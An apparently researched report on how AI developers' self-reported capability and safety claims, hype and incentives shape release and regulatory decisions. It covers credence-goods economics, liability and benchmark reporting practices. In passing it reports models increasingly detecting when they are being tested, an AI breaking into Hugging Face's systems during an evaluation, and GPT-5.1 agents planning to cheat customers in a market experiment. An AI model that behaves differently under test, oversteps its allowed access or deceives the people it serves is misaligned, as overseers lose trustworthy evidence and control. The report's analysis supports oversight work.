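# How Hype About AI Capabilities Distorts the Evidence for Safety Decisions

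## Which safety decisions depend on what AI companies say about their models?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also produce most of the evidence about it. Around the launch of a new model, the system behind a product such as ChatGPT, the developer publishes test results on what the model can do, how much it could help a criminal and how well its safeguards hold. Governments, customers and the developers themselves use those results to decide how to handle the model, and the developers profit from the impression the results leave. One common outcome is hype, which is overstatement that spreads through marketing, media and investors and raises expectations. Hype can lead a government to prepare for imaginary dangers. But many AI abilities that critics dismissed as hype have turned out to be real, so a government can also go wrong by ignoring real dangers.

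On 7 August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in the company's own safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and postponed the launch, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Test results were part of the reason, but in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also pointed to a recent incident in which its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers, during a security evaluation.

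After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the rating means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that Astra had found two such flaws during testing and chained them together. OpenAI planned a general release but reserved the strongest hacking features for a small group of testers. It conceded that this restriction would also stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems.

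OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and chose the response. A report of outside tests, published three months after OpenAI acted, supported its judgement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had tried several OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range, a mock corporate network for practising attacks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one.

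### The decisions

Release is the most visible of these decisions, and developers seldom choose simply between releasing a model and withholding it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain requests about biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 has looser blocks, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic had already restricted an earlier Mythos model in April 2026.

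A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and it is supposed to make choices about safeguards predictable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic's framework separates models that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon from models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company placed Mythos 5.1 in the first class, not the second, "with some uncertainty", and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Uncertainty can also make developers more cautious. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

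The developer can also change the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework as voluntary, and the company put three new versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An outsider cannot tell from the number of revisions whether a company is changing its thresholds because it is learning how to measure these capabilities or because it found the old thresholds inconvenient.

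Governments mostly work from the same material, and the US government has little power to demand more. An order that President Trump signed in mid-2026 set up a 30-day review of the most capable models before launch. Companies take part voluntarily, and the government cannot approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

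Official warnings, in turn, steer spending on defence. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) describes a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors from Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors cross-border financial risk. Bailey ranked the cyber risk from frontier AI (the most advanced models) above every other immediate concern for the financial system. He told financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at many companies at once. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, calls these models a "game changer" for attackers but also expects them to help defenders find and fix flaws faster. A bank that follows this advice has to pay for quicker repairs and more security staff, and how much it should spend depends on how good the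 models really are.

The slowest decision is when to legislate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Much of what US legislators first heard came from industry. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most of the speakers, by a wide margin, represented technology companies. Leach found that participants used accounts of AI's future to argue for some kinds of regulation and cast the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American. The study cannot show that the testimony changed any senator's vote.

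### The evidence and who produces it

These decisions depend on capability claims, which are about what a model can do, whether useful or dangerous, and safety claims, which are that a model, with its safeguards, is unlikely to cause serious harm. A very capable model can still be safe enough to release if its safeguards work, so evidence for one kind of claim does not settle the other.

Many capability claims rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Academics, companies and non-profit groups all write benchmarks, but a new model's first scores usually come from its developer. Scores from the developer are called first-party results, and scores from anyone else are called third-party results. The developer also chooses which scores to publish, so it can publish only the favourable ones, which is called selective reporting.

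The scores appear in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, covers training data, the company's internal use of the model, the model's abilities in biology, hacking and AI research, and its safeguards. The card centres on dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer's staff usually run these tests, and colleagues may review them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, for example, reviewed the results for the o3 and o4-mini models (OpenAI, 2025).

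A dangerous-capability test can make a model look safer than it is. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts and repeated attempts. If testers try less hard than a determined attacker would, they may report a capable model as harmless. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical reading of the GPT-6.2 system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new Astra showed more signs of this awareness than the previous one.

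Third-party testers include the UK institute, a US government centre called CAISSI, and METR, a non-profit research group. Anthropic reported that METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 agreed with its own low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. These testers need the developer's permission to see a model before launch, and lately they have also needed political permission. The White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute could test them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). CAISSI is nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to a November story from PBS News, *AP sources* (2026).

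AI developers are nearly the only possible source of evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI development. They use staff surveys, which ask employees how much a model helps them or whether it could replace a colleague, and other internal measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Outside tests of the model were consistent with that, but outsiders cannot observe the pace of work inside the company.

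The company responsible for an incident often writes the report on it, but there is usually a victim who can contradict the company, so incident reports are harder to distort than test scores. They can change a risk assessment that testing had not changed. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misbehaving models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. An incident report may also contain a new safety claim. OpenAI had turned off its normal safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and it later stated, based on its own retrospective testing, that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

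### Overclaiming, underclaiming and hype

Overclaiming means stating more capability or more safety than the evidence supports. Underclaiming means stating less capability than a system has, and both a model's maker and its critics can do it. Hype is overclaiming that has spread through marketing, media and investors and raised expectations. Opponents can add to hype by accident through criti-hype, in which they criticize or warn about a technology while assuming it is as powerful as advertised, and so help to advertise it.

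Scholars who study hype focus less on individual false statements than on what the hype achieves. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, defines hype as exaggerated talk about the future that people use deliberately to win money, attention and political support, and that always benefits some parties at the expense of others. Vague promises last longest, because when a technology has no fixed purpose, its promoters can respond to a disappointment by promising something else. They can't do this with a drug such as insulin, which either works or fails. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" to mean promises to transform civilisation at some undefined later date, which nobody can check now. The main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform any intellectual task a human can.

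In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coin "glosslighting" for the use of a familiar term in a narrow technical sense, so that the audience hears the everyday meaning and the speaker can retreat to the technical one when challenged. This can happen without any intent to deceive. "Alignment" is one of their examples: the public hears moral harmony with human values, while developers usually measure something much narrower. OpenAI launched Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Mowshowitz thought the same model "pretty misaligned". Both statements could be true under different definitions, and a customer would have trouble finding out which one OpenAI used.

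These accounts explain how exaggerated claims spread, but they are much less useful for judging whether a particular claim is exaggerated, and they tend to assume that it is. Belsunces Gonçalves starts from the premise that AGI is not technically feasible. Leach writes that models copy and do not learn, which is hard to reconcile with a model that found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them. The idea of deep hype also fits forecasts better than it fits claims like OpenAI's rating of Astra, which described a present ability that a government laboratory could test.

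### Who gains from which error

The seller's interest depends on what the claim is about.

| Object of the claim | Example | Error that usually pays the seller | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful capability | OpenAI presents Astra as state of the art in software engineering | Overclaiming | Customers and investors pay for ability |
| Dangerous capability | Anthropic sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities | Underclaiming | A lower rating means fewer safeguards, an earlier launch and less official attention |
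| Safety | OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in | Overclaiming | Buyers, insurers and regulators want reassurance |

The first two rows often describe one skill. A model that finds a security flaw for an engineer to fix can find the same flaw for an attacker, and OpenAI listed cybersecurity among Astra's selling points while rating it a critical danger. Biology has the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life scientists, puts tests of medicinal chemistry and genomics under "beneficial" capabilities and tests of virology troubleshooting under dangerous ones. A company therefore gains by overstating what a model does for customers and understating what it does for attackers, even when the two can't be cleanly separated.

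The most obvious incentive is sales. Fundraising is a stronger one for companies that spend far more than they earn, because their investors are betting on future earnings. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital thrives on companies with no immediate profit and on persuasive stories about markets that do not yet exist. Share prices now matter too, because Anthropic went public in November 2026 and its statements about its next model are also news for its shareholders. Recruitment can reward claims of either capability or caution, since some researchers want to join the leading laboratory and others the one that seems most careful. A developer may also play down a danger to avoid new regulation, or play it up to win rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Some critics suspect that warnings of danger are themselves a sales pitch.

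A company's motive for making a claim does not prove the claim false. OpenAI's rating of Astra delayed a product and annoyed some paying users, and Anthropic raised its stated risk a few months before it sold shares to the public. A motive is still a reason to check the claim, but checking is difficult because AI safety is much like a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it.

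Critics have motives too. Academics gain standing by exposing what others missed, and hype is now a research field, which held its first conference in Barcelona in September 2025. A scholar in that field has little to gain from finding that a company described its product accurately. Campaigners' motives depend on their cause. A group that warns of catastrophe attracts donors and attention when models look powerful, while a group that objects to the industry's energy use or treatment of workers has a better case if the product barely works. Reporters need a story, and they can get one from either an impressive model or a dangerous one. TechSpot's headline on Astra mentioned OpenAI's "AGI era" in the first half and the critical rating in the second.

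## Why can't buyers and regulators check the claims for themselves?

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) credits the first version of this scheme to Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 distinguished search goods from experience goods. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a shirt, before paying for it, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by trying it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't fully judge even afterwards. The usual example is a car repair. The owner of a car that won't start doesn't know whether it needs a new part or ten minutes' cleaning, but the mechanic does. If the mechanic replaces the part, the owner can tell that the car now starts, but not whether cleaning would have been enough.

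A dishonest mechanic can profit from this in three ways. Undertreatment means doing too little, so that the owner pays and the car still doesn't work. Overtreatment means doing too much, such as replacing sound parts. Overcharging means billing for more work than was done, such as charging for a filter that was never changed. Similarly, an AI developer can run a cheap safety test when a thorough one is needed, add restrictions that burden users more than they protect anyone, or describe its testing as more thorough than it was.

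Economists use "credence good" for two slightly different problems. A car owner doesn't know what repair the car needs but can see whether it worked. Someone buying dolphin-friendly tuna knows what they want but can't tell whether they got it, because the tuna tastes the same either way. AI safety has both problems. A hospital that buys a chatbot doesn't know how much safety testing the chatbot needed and can't see how much the developer did. Most of the experiments below study the car-repair problem, where customers can at least notice a failure, so the results probably understate the difficulty with AI.

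### When sellers have a reason to be honest

In the standard model of credence goods, whether fraud occurs depends on four conditions. Liability means that the seller has to solve the customer's problem. Verifiability means that the customer can see which service the seller performed, though not whether it was necessary. Commitment means that a customer who consults a seller must accept the recommended service and pay for it. The last condition is that customers are alike, so a seller can't gain by telling different customers different things. If commitment holds and customers are alike, then in theory either liability or verifiability is enough to make the market efficient.

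A garage that is liable for fixing the car can't do too little work, and it has no reason to do too much, since unnecessary work costs it money. It therefore does the right repair but charges the top price every time. Customers expect this and refuse to pay more than the repair is worth to them, so the overcharging leaves the garage with more of the money but doesn't lead to wasted work.

The effect of verifiability depends on the garage's prices. If the garage earns the same profit on a minor repair as on a major one, it has no reason to recommend the wrong one, and a customer who knows the garage's costs can work that out. But the conclusions of the early research on this depended heavily on each author's assumptions, according to a survey by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020).

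The assumptions fit AI poorly. Customers range from students to hospitals, a business can consult several developers before choosing one, and few outsiders can watch a developer run its safety tests. The remaining condition is liability, which also mattered most in the laboratory.

### The repair shop in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues built a credence-goods market with 936 students. Each group had four sellers and four customers, who traded for real money over 16 rounds. The trades worked like car repairs. Each customer had an even chance of needing a minor or a major repair and didn't know which. A working car was worth 10 points to the customer. A minor repair cost the seller 2 points, and a major repair, which fixed either problem, cost 6. Sellers posted a price for each repair, and customers decided whether to buy. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

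The researchers then switched four features on and off, in all 16 combinations: liability, verifiability, reputation (customers could recognise a seller who had served them before) and competition (customers could choose among all four sellers).

For a market with none of these features, theory predicted no trade. The seller earns most by doing the minor repair and charging for the major one. The minor repair fixes the car half the time, so it is worth 5 points on average to the customer. The customer can keep 1.6 points by staying out of the market, and prices were whole numbers, so the customer will pay at most 3. At that price the seller makes 1 point, less than the 1.6 points from staying out, so the seller stays out too.

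| Features switched on | Customers who bought | Share of possible gains achieved | Needed a major repair, got a minor one | Paid for a major repair, got a minor one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 62% |
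| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 79% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 14% | 64% | 62% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | 92% | Impossible | 70% |

Liability changed the market greatly, but verifiability alone had almost no effect, contrary to the theory. Prices were part of the reason verifiability failed. Under the most common price list, buyers paid 6 points for a minor repair and 8 for a major one, which would have split the gains fairly if sellers were honest. But sellers earned 4 points on a minor repair and only 2 on a major one, so they made more by giving everyone the minor repair. Sellers set prices that earned them the same profit on both repairs in only about 4% of cases, and even then many recommended the wrong repair.

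An unregulated AI market would have to rely on reputation and competition, and in this experiment neither made sellers reliably do enough work. Reputation brought in more customers and reduced overcharging, but customers who needed a major repair were no more likely to get one. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may have made customers too trusting. Competition lowered prices by about 2 points and increased trade, but it didn't make sellers more honest overall. However, customers knew only their own history with a seller, and a public record of every seller's conduct might have worked better.

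In the market with none of the four safeguards, 27% of sellers provided the right repair in every round, although cheating would have been profitable. But customers can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones in advance.

Liability also worked better in the experiment than it would in practice, because the software removed the option of an inadequate repair and nobody had to sue, prove fault or collect damages. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that a real court would have to establish what happened, which is hard when the harm is something like pain, and that the customer's own behaviour may have contributed. An AI developer could argue, for instance, that the user had bypassed its safeguards. Customers also paid more under liability, an average of 7.8 points compared with 7.1 without liability or any other safeguard.

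*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) replaced the students with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, as both sellers and customers. In single-round markets without safeguards, sellers with no stated goal always planned to do the minor repair and charge for the major one, and customers stayed out of the market. With liability, every customer entered. Over 16 rounds without liability, prices fell and most customers started buying, but the sellers kept planning to cheat. Verifiability again made little difference. The effect of reputation depended on the sellers' prompt. When it told sellers to maximise their own payoff, each group of customers earned $55 in game money if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they couldn't. When it gave sellers no goal, each group earned more if they could recognise sellers, $184 compared with $103.

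Changing the sellers' instructions had the largest effect. Sellers prompted to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff, rarely did too little work. But the fairness group did more unnecessary major repairs, and the total-payoff group set prices so low that they lost money. An AI seller's honesty depended mainly on what its owner had told it to pursue, whereas the honest minority in the human experiment acted on their own scruples.

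It is therefore useful for customers to know the owner's instructions. *Three Ceilings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Erlei in which, under transparency rules, markets where human experts used AI did better than all-human markets. The gains vanished when sellers could obscure their actions. Both of Erlei's studies strengthen the case for liability and for open instructions, but AI provides or buys the service in them, so they don't test whether a buyer can judge the safety of an AI model.

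### How large the penalty has to be

A developer can often escape liability because nobody can prove where the harm came from. Suppose a thorough safety test costs $4 million more than a cheaper one and cuts the chance of serious harm over a year from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that when harm occurs, investigators trace it to the developer a quarter of the time. The thorough test then lowers the developer's chance of having to pay damages by 0.25 × 8 = 2 percentage points, so it saves the developer money on average only if the damages exceed $4 million / 0.02 = $200 million.

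Suppose the harm would cost its victims 100 units, and investigators can trace one case in four to the developer. The thorough test costs 4 units and prevents 8 units of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if a court makes the developer pay 100 units when it is caught, the test saves the developer only 2 units on average, and a developer that cares only about money will choose the cheap test. If investigators could trace every case, damages of 50 units would be enough to cover the thorough test's cost. When they trace one case in four, damages have to be four times the harm to give the developer the same incentive as paying for all the harm it causes.

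Rare disasters are much harder to deter this way. If the thorough test cuts the risk from 0.1% to 0.02%, with the other numbers unchanged, the necessary damages rise to 20,000 units. Few companies could pay that, and raising a penalty above the value of everything a company owns gives it no further reason to be careful.

A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. *Three Ceilings* reviews a long line of economic research in which a warranty signals quality that buyers can't see, because the promise costs a careful seller less than a careless one. In the example, a promise to pay 300 units for any harm that investigators trace to the developer would cost it an average of 7.5 units a year after the cheap test and 1.5 after the thorough one. The saving of 6 units would more than cover the cost of the thorough test, so a buyer could reasonably infer that a developer making this promise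 had run that test. The inference fails if the developer couldn't pay 300 units or expects to avoid blame.

### Which qualities of AI can users judge?

Everyday usefulness is largely an experience good, meaning that buyers can judge it by using the product. A programmer sees whether the code runs, and a subscriber who finds the answers useless can cancel. This limits how long a developer can exaggerate how useful its product is, at least to customers who use it for ordinary work.

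Users can't always tell whether an AI's output is right. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) points out that code may fail only in unusual cases, and that a legal or medical answer can persuade a layperson and still be wrong. According to MIT Sloan's description of *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, AI has made work cheap to produce but not to judge. As models take on longer and harder jobs, more of their usefulness may therefore become hard for users to check.

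Safety against rare harm is much closer to a credence good, because a year without serious harm is weak evidence of safety. In the liability example, a developer that used the thorough test has a 98% chance of getting through the year without serious harm, and one that used the cheap test has a 90% chance. A buyer who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the developer tested thoroughly at 52% after one harmless year and 60% after five, assuming the developer's testing habits stayed the same. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. The buyer also may not hear about a failure. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts will notice nothing if the same model helps a stranger plan an attack.

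A regulator can learn faster by running many tests. If a system fails at random and the tests resemble real use, about 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Computers can run that many trials, but making the trials resemble what an inventive attacker will do is much harder. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a safety certificate based on this kind of statistical evidence, which would give regulators an upper limit on the probability of failure without access to a model's inner workings. The guarantee covers only the range of inputs that the certificate specifies, so it does not cover new types of attack.

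Outsiders can confirm a dangerous ability more easily than they can rule it out. One successful break-in proves that a model has the skill, but a hundred failed attempts could mean either that it lacks the skill or that the testers failed to elicit it. The UK AI Security Institute could therefore support OpenAI's high rating of Astra with a set of successful attacks. A low rating would have been much harder to confirm, and this asymmetry favours a developer that understates danger.

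Cheaper checks would help buyers, though free checks may not help them most. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models an expert who sets prices and a customer who can pay to verify the expert's advice. The customer gains when verification has a moderate cost, because the possibility of a check makes the advice more credible. If verification is prohibitively expensive, the customer wastefully rejects some of the advice and gains nothing overall. If it is free, the expert sets prices that capture the whole benefit. That last result depends on the seller's power over prices, which matters less to a regulator whose aim is to prevent harm to the public.

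### Why don't safer developers prove it?

If buyers can't recognise quality, sellers of good products suffer along with their customers. George Akerlof modelled this in 1970 with a market where some goods are "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI. Suppose a good AI system is worth 27 coins to a user and a bad one 4.5, and half the systems on sale are bad. A user who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 15.75. If a good system costs 18 to supply, the makers of good systems leave the market, users realise that only bad systems remain, and the price drops to 4.5. Developers of useful models won't leave over this, since users can see that the models are useful, but they may stop paying for safety that users can't see.

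Sellers of good products can publish proof of their quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 why this should force nearly all sellers to be open. If four developers had models that would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a trustworthy safety test, and all of them stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 60. The developers with 90 and 70 would do better by publishing. Buyers would then assume that the silent ones average 40, so the developer with 50 would publish too, and buyers could infer that the last one had 30. Economists call this unravelling. It works without a law if buyers can trust the scores, publishing costs nothing, and buyers treat silence as bad news.

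AI meets these requirements poorly. Buyers can't easily confirm the scores, and publishing details can help competitors or attackers. When a developer reports no score, buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or the test was never run, and a developer that fears a bad result has a reason not to run it. A model also has many qualities, so developers can easily report only the favourable ones. Erlei and colleagues note that unravelling is often incomplete even for simpler products. When nutrition labels were voluntary, for example, makers of healthier food used them, but makers of unhealthy food often didn't.

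Even truthful proof of reliability may not be enough if few users understand it. Zhang and colleagues model two AI companies that each choose between a cheap, fast model and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more. The company with the reliable model can buy a certificate that is always truthful, but only some users understand it. The average user sees an advantage equal to the share of users who understand the certificate, multiplied by the value of the extra reliability, minus the nuisance of the slower speed. If the extra reliability is worth 10 and the slower speed reduces the model's value by 3, the reliable model is really worth 7 more to each user. But if only 20% of users understand the certificate, the advantage the average user sees is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so the reliable model seems worse than the fast one.

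In some cases both companies then choose the unreliable model, even though society would be better off if one company offered the reliable model. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. They draw on work by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, who showed in 2003 that voluntary disclosure can fail when some customers don't understand it, and that mandatory disclosure can then help.

The theoretical model also distinguishes between remedies that policy debates often treat as interchangeable. Better certificates help more users reward quality. A minimum standard bans the worst AI models, even for uses where a cheap one would do. Liability makes unreliable AI models more expensive for the companies that sell them, and it doesn't depend on users understanding anything. These results are all theoretical, with no measurement of how many real users understand a safety report. The theoretical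 model also leaves out harm to people who aren't customers. Including it would probably make the trap worse, since even users who understood the certificate might not pay to protect a stranger.

### What buyers do with the information they get

Erlei and colleagues tested disclosure on 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a skin image showed cancer or whether a hotel review was fake, and earned 30 coins for every correct answer. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. In different versions, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label carried by every good system and a third of the bad ones.

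Without labels, participants misjudged how many systems were bad, and their estimates didn't significantly improve even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was correct. They used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad.

Accuracy labels didn't change how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. With three bad systems in ten, the labels raised earnings by about 36 coins per ten decisions, or a little more than one extra correct answer. With six bad systems the gain was 24 coins, and with nine it was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of this decline occurs because more of the systems with a high accuracy label are bad. With three bad systems, seven of the eight that carry the label are good, but with nine bad systems, only one of the four is. An impressive benchmark score is therefore less useful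 when more poor products can also achieve it.

Another group saw everything they needed to identify the one good system among the nine bad ones. They earned far more than people without labels, but still handed over only 58% of their decisions. The experiment also tested disclosure under favorable conditions, because the labels were truthful and sellers couldn't choose what to reveal.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what vendors choose to disclose when they fill in a questionnaire from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that share tools for buying and overseeing AI. The questionnaire asks 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance and intended use. The researchers scored 39 completed questionnaires on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 vendors and officials.

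Vendors were fairly good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 earned the top score for this. None earned the top score for performance testing, which required them to give results, describe the method and say who did the testing. More than half gave no performance results, and most of these named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. A typical answer from the vendors that did give results was "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", with no description of the test. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so officials couldn't repeat the tests or compare products.

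The interviews suggest why vendors said so little. The Coalition publishes many of the completed questionnaires in a searchable registry, and several vendors treated theirs as an advertisement. They also worried that competitors would read their answers, since public-records laws can expose what a company tells a government. Some officials didn't want technical detail. One told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know what problem the product solved. Others wanted the detail, but their agencies lacked the staff to interpret it. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is useful for starting a conversation with a vendor but is a poor basis for certifying a product. They recommend combining it with independent audits, trials and direct testing.

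The sample is small and includes only vendors who volunteered to answer, so it can't show how the whole market behaves. Most of the vendors interviewed worked for small companies that sold products such as chatbots for residents and had far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic. Many had built their products on another company's model and said they couldn't describe training data they had never seen. To find out how safe such a chatbot is, a city therefore has to rely on the developer of the underlying model, with which it may have no contract.

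## How well do claims about what models can do hold up when others measure them?

An outsider can check many capability claims by giving a model the same test its developer used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and compared the results with published scores. The published scores ranged from 2.7 percentage points below Epoch AI's (for Mistral Large) to 2.8 points above (for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick), and none of the differences was statistically significant.

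Epoch AI's scores have a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so its check would usually miss a three-point exaggeration by any one developer. But averaged across the eight models, the published scores were 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about 1 point, so these developers can't have been exaggerating by much as a group. A smaller research project, described on its methods page *How We Built This*, matched developers' scores with third-party scores up to March 2026. It found that the developers' scores were about 0.2 points higher on average, though only 15 benchmarks had enough data for a comparison.

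These checks test whether developers report their scores accurately. They can't detect whether a model was trained on the test questions, because such a model will score just as well when an outsider runs the same test.

Most scores have only one source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results, covering 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of these combinations, only one party had reported a score, often an outside tester rather than the model's developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, and for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks.

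When several organisations scored the same model on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This looks much worse than Epoch AI's finding, but the 5% threshold does not account for chance variation, and organisations can run the same benchmark in very different ways.

### The conditions of the test

Scores on the same benchmark can come from tests that differ in the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples the model sees first, and how long it may reason before answering. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI reported 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, after letting GPT-4o reason step by step. The rival models in the same chart had answered without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' conditions. OpenAI explained the difference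 in a caption, but a reader who looked only at the chart would have credited the model with 1.5 points that came from the testing method.

Developers can test their models under flattering conditions without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. The study ran each model with many plausible prompts and compared the results with the developer's published score. Most models' published scores were above the median result, whereas about half would have been if developers had picked prompts at random. The study calls this "prompt hacking" and notes that a developer may simply have reported the prompt that worked best during development.

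Comparisons between models are less reliable when the scores come from different sources. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. The developers reran the rival models under a single set of conditions in only eight, and only eight reports included any third-party evaluation.

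Outsiders often can't find out how a model was tested. Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer, and found at least one missing for 96.5% of results. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had published a score, the outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers reported none. An outsider who gets a lower score than the developer therefore can't easily tell whether the developer exaggerated or used a better prompt.

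A model's best score, measured under favourable conditions, can be useful. A company that will work on its prompts for weeks may learn more from it than from the model's typical score, and so may someone assessing how dangerous the model is. But the best score misleads a customer who will type in ordinary questions, or who compares it with a rival model's typical score.

### The best of ten tries

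Selective reporting can raise a score even if every individual test is fair. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest result. Each result is the model's true level plus an independent random error, and the errors follow a bell curve. If one result has probability *F* of falling below a given level, the highest of the ten has probability *F*¹⁰, because all ten must fall below it. The median of the highest result is the level at which *F*¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives *F* = 0.933. On a bell curve, that level is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which here is the model's true level.

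The published score will therefore typically be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Each further try adds less to the excess, which averages 0.56 standard deviations for two tries, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty.

One public dispute over such claims concerned Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions on the site and published a rating only for the one they chose to release. They identified these hidden entries by asking thousands of anonymous models who had made them. Meta had 27 in the run-up to the launch of Llama 4, Google had ten, and academic laboratories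 had none. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site.

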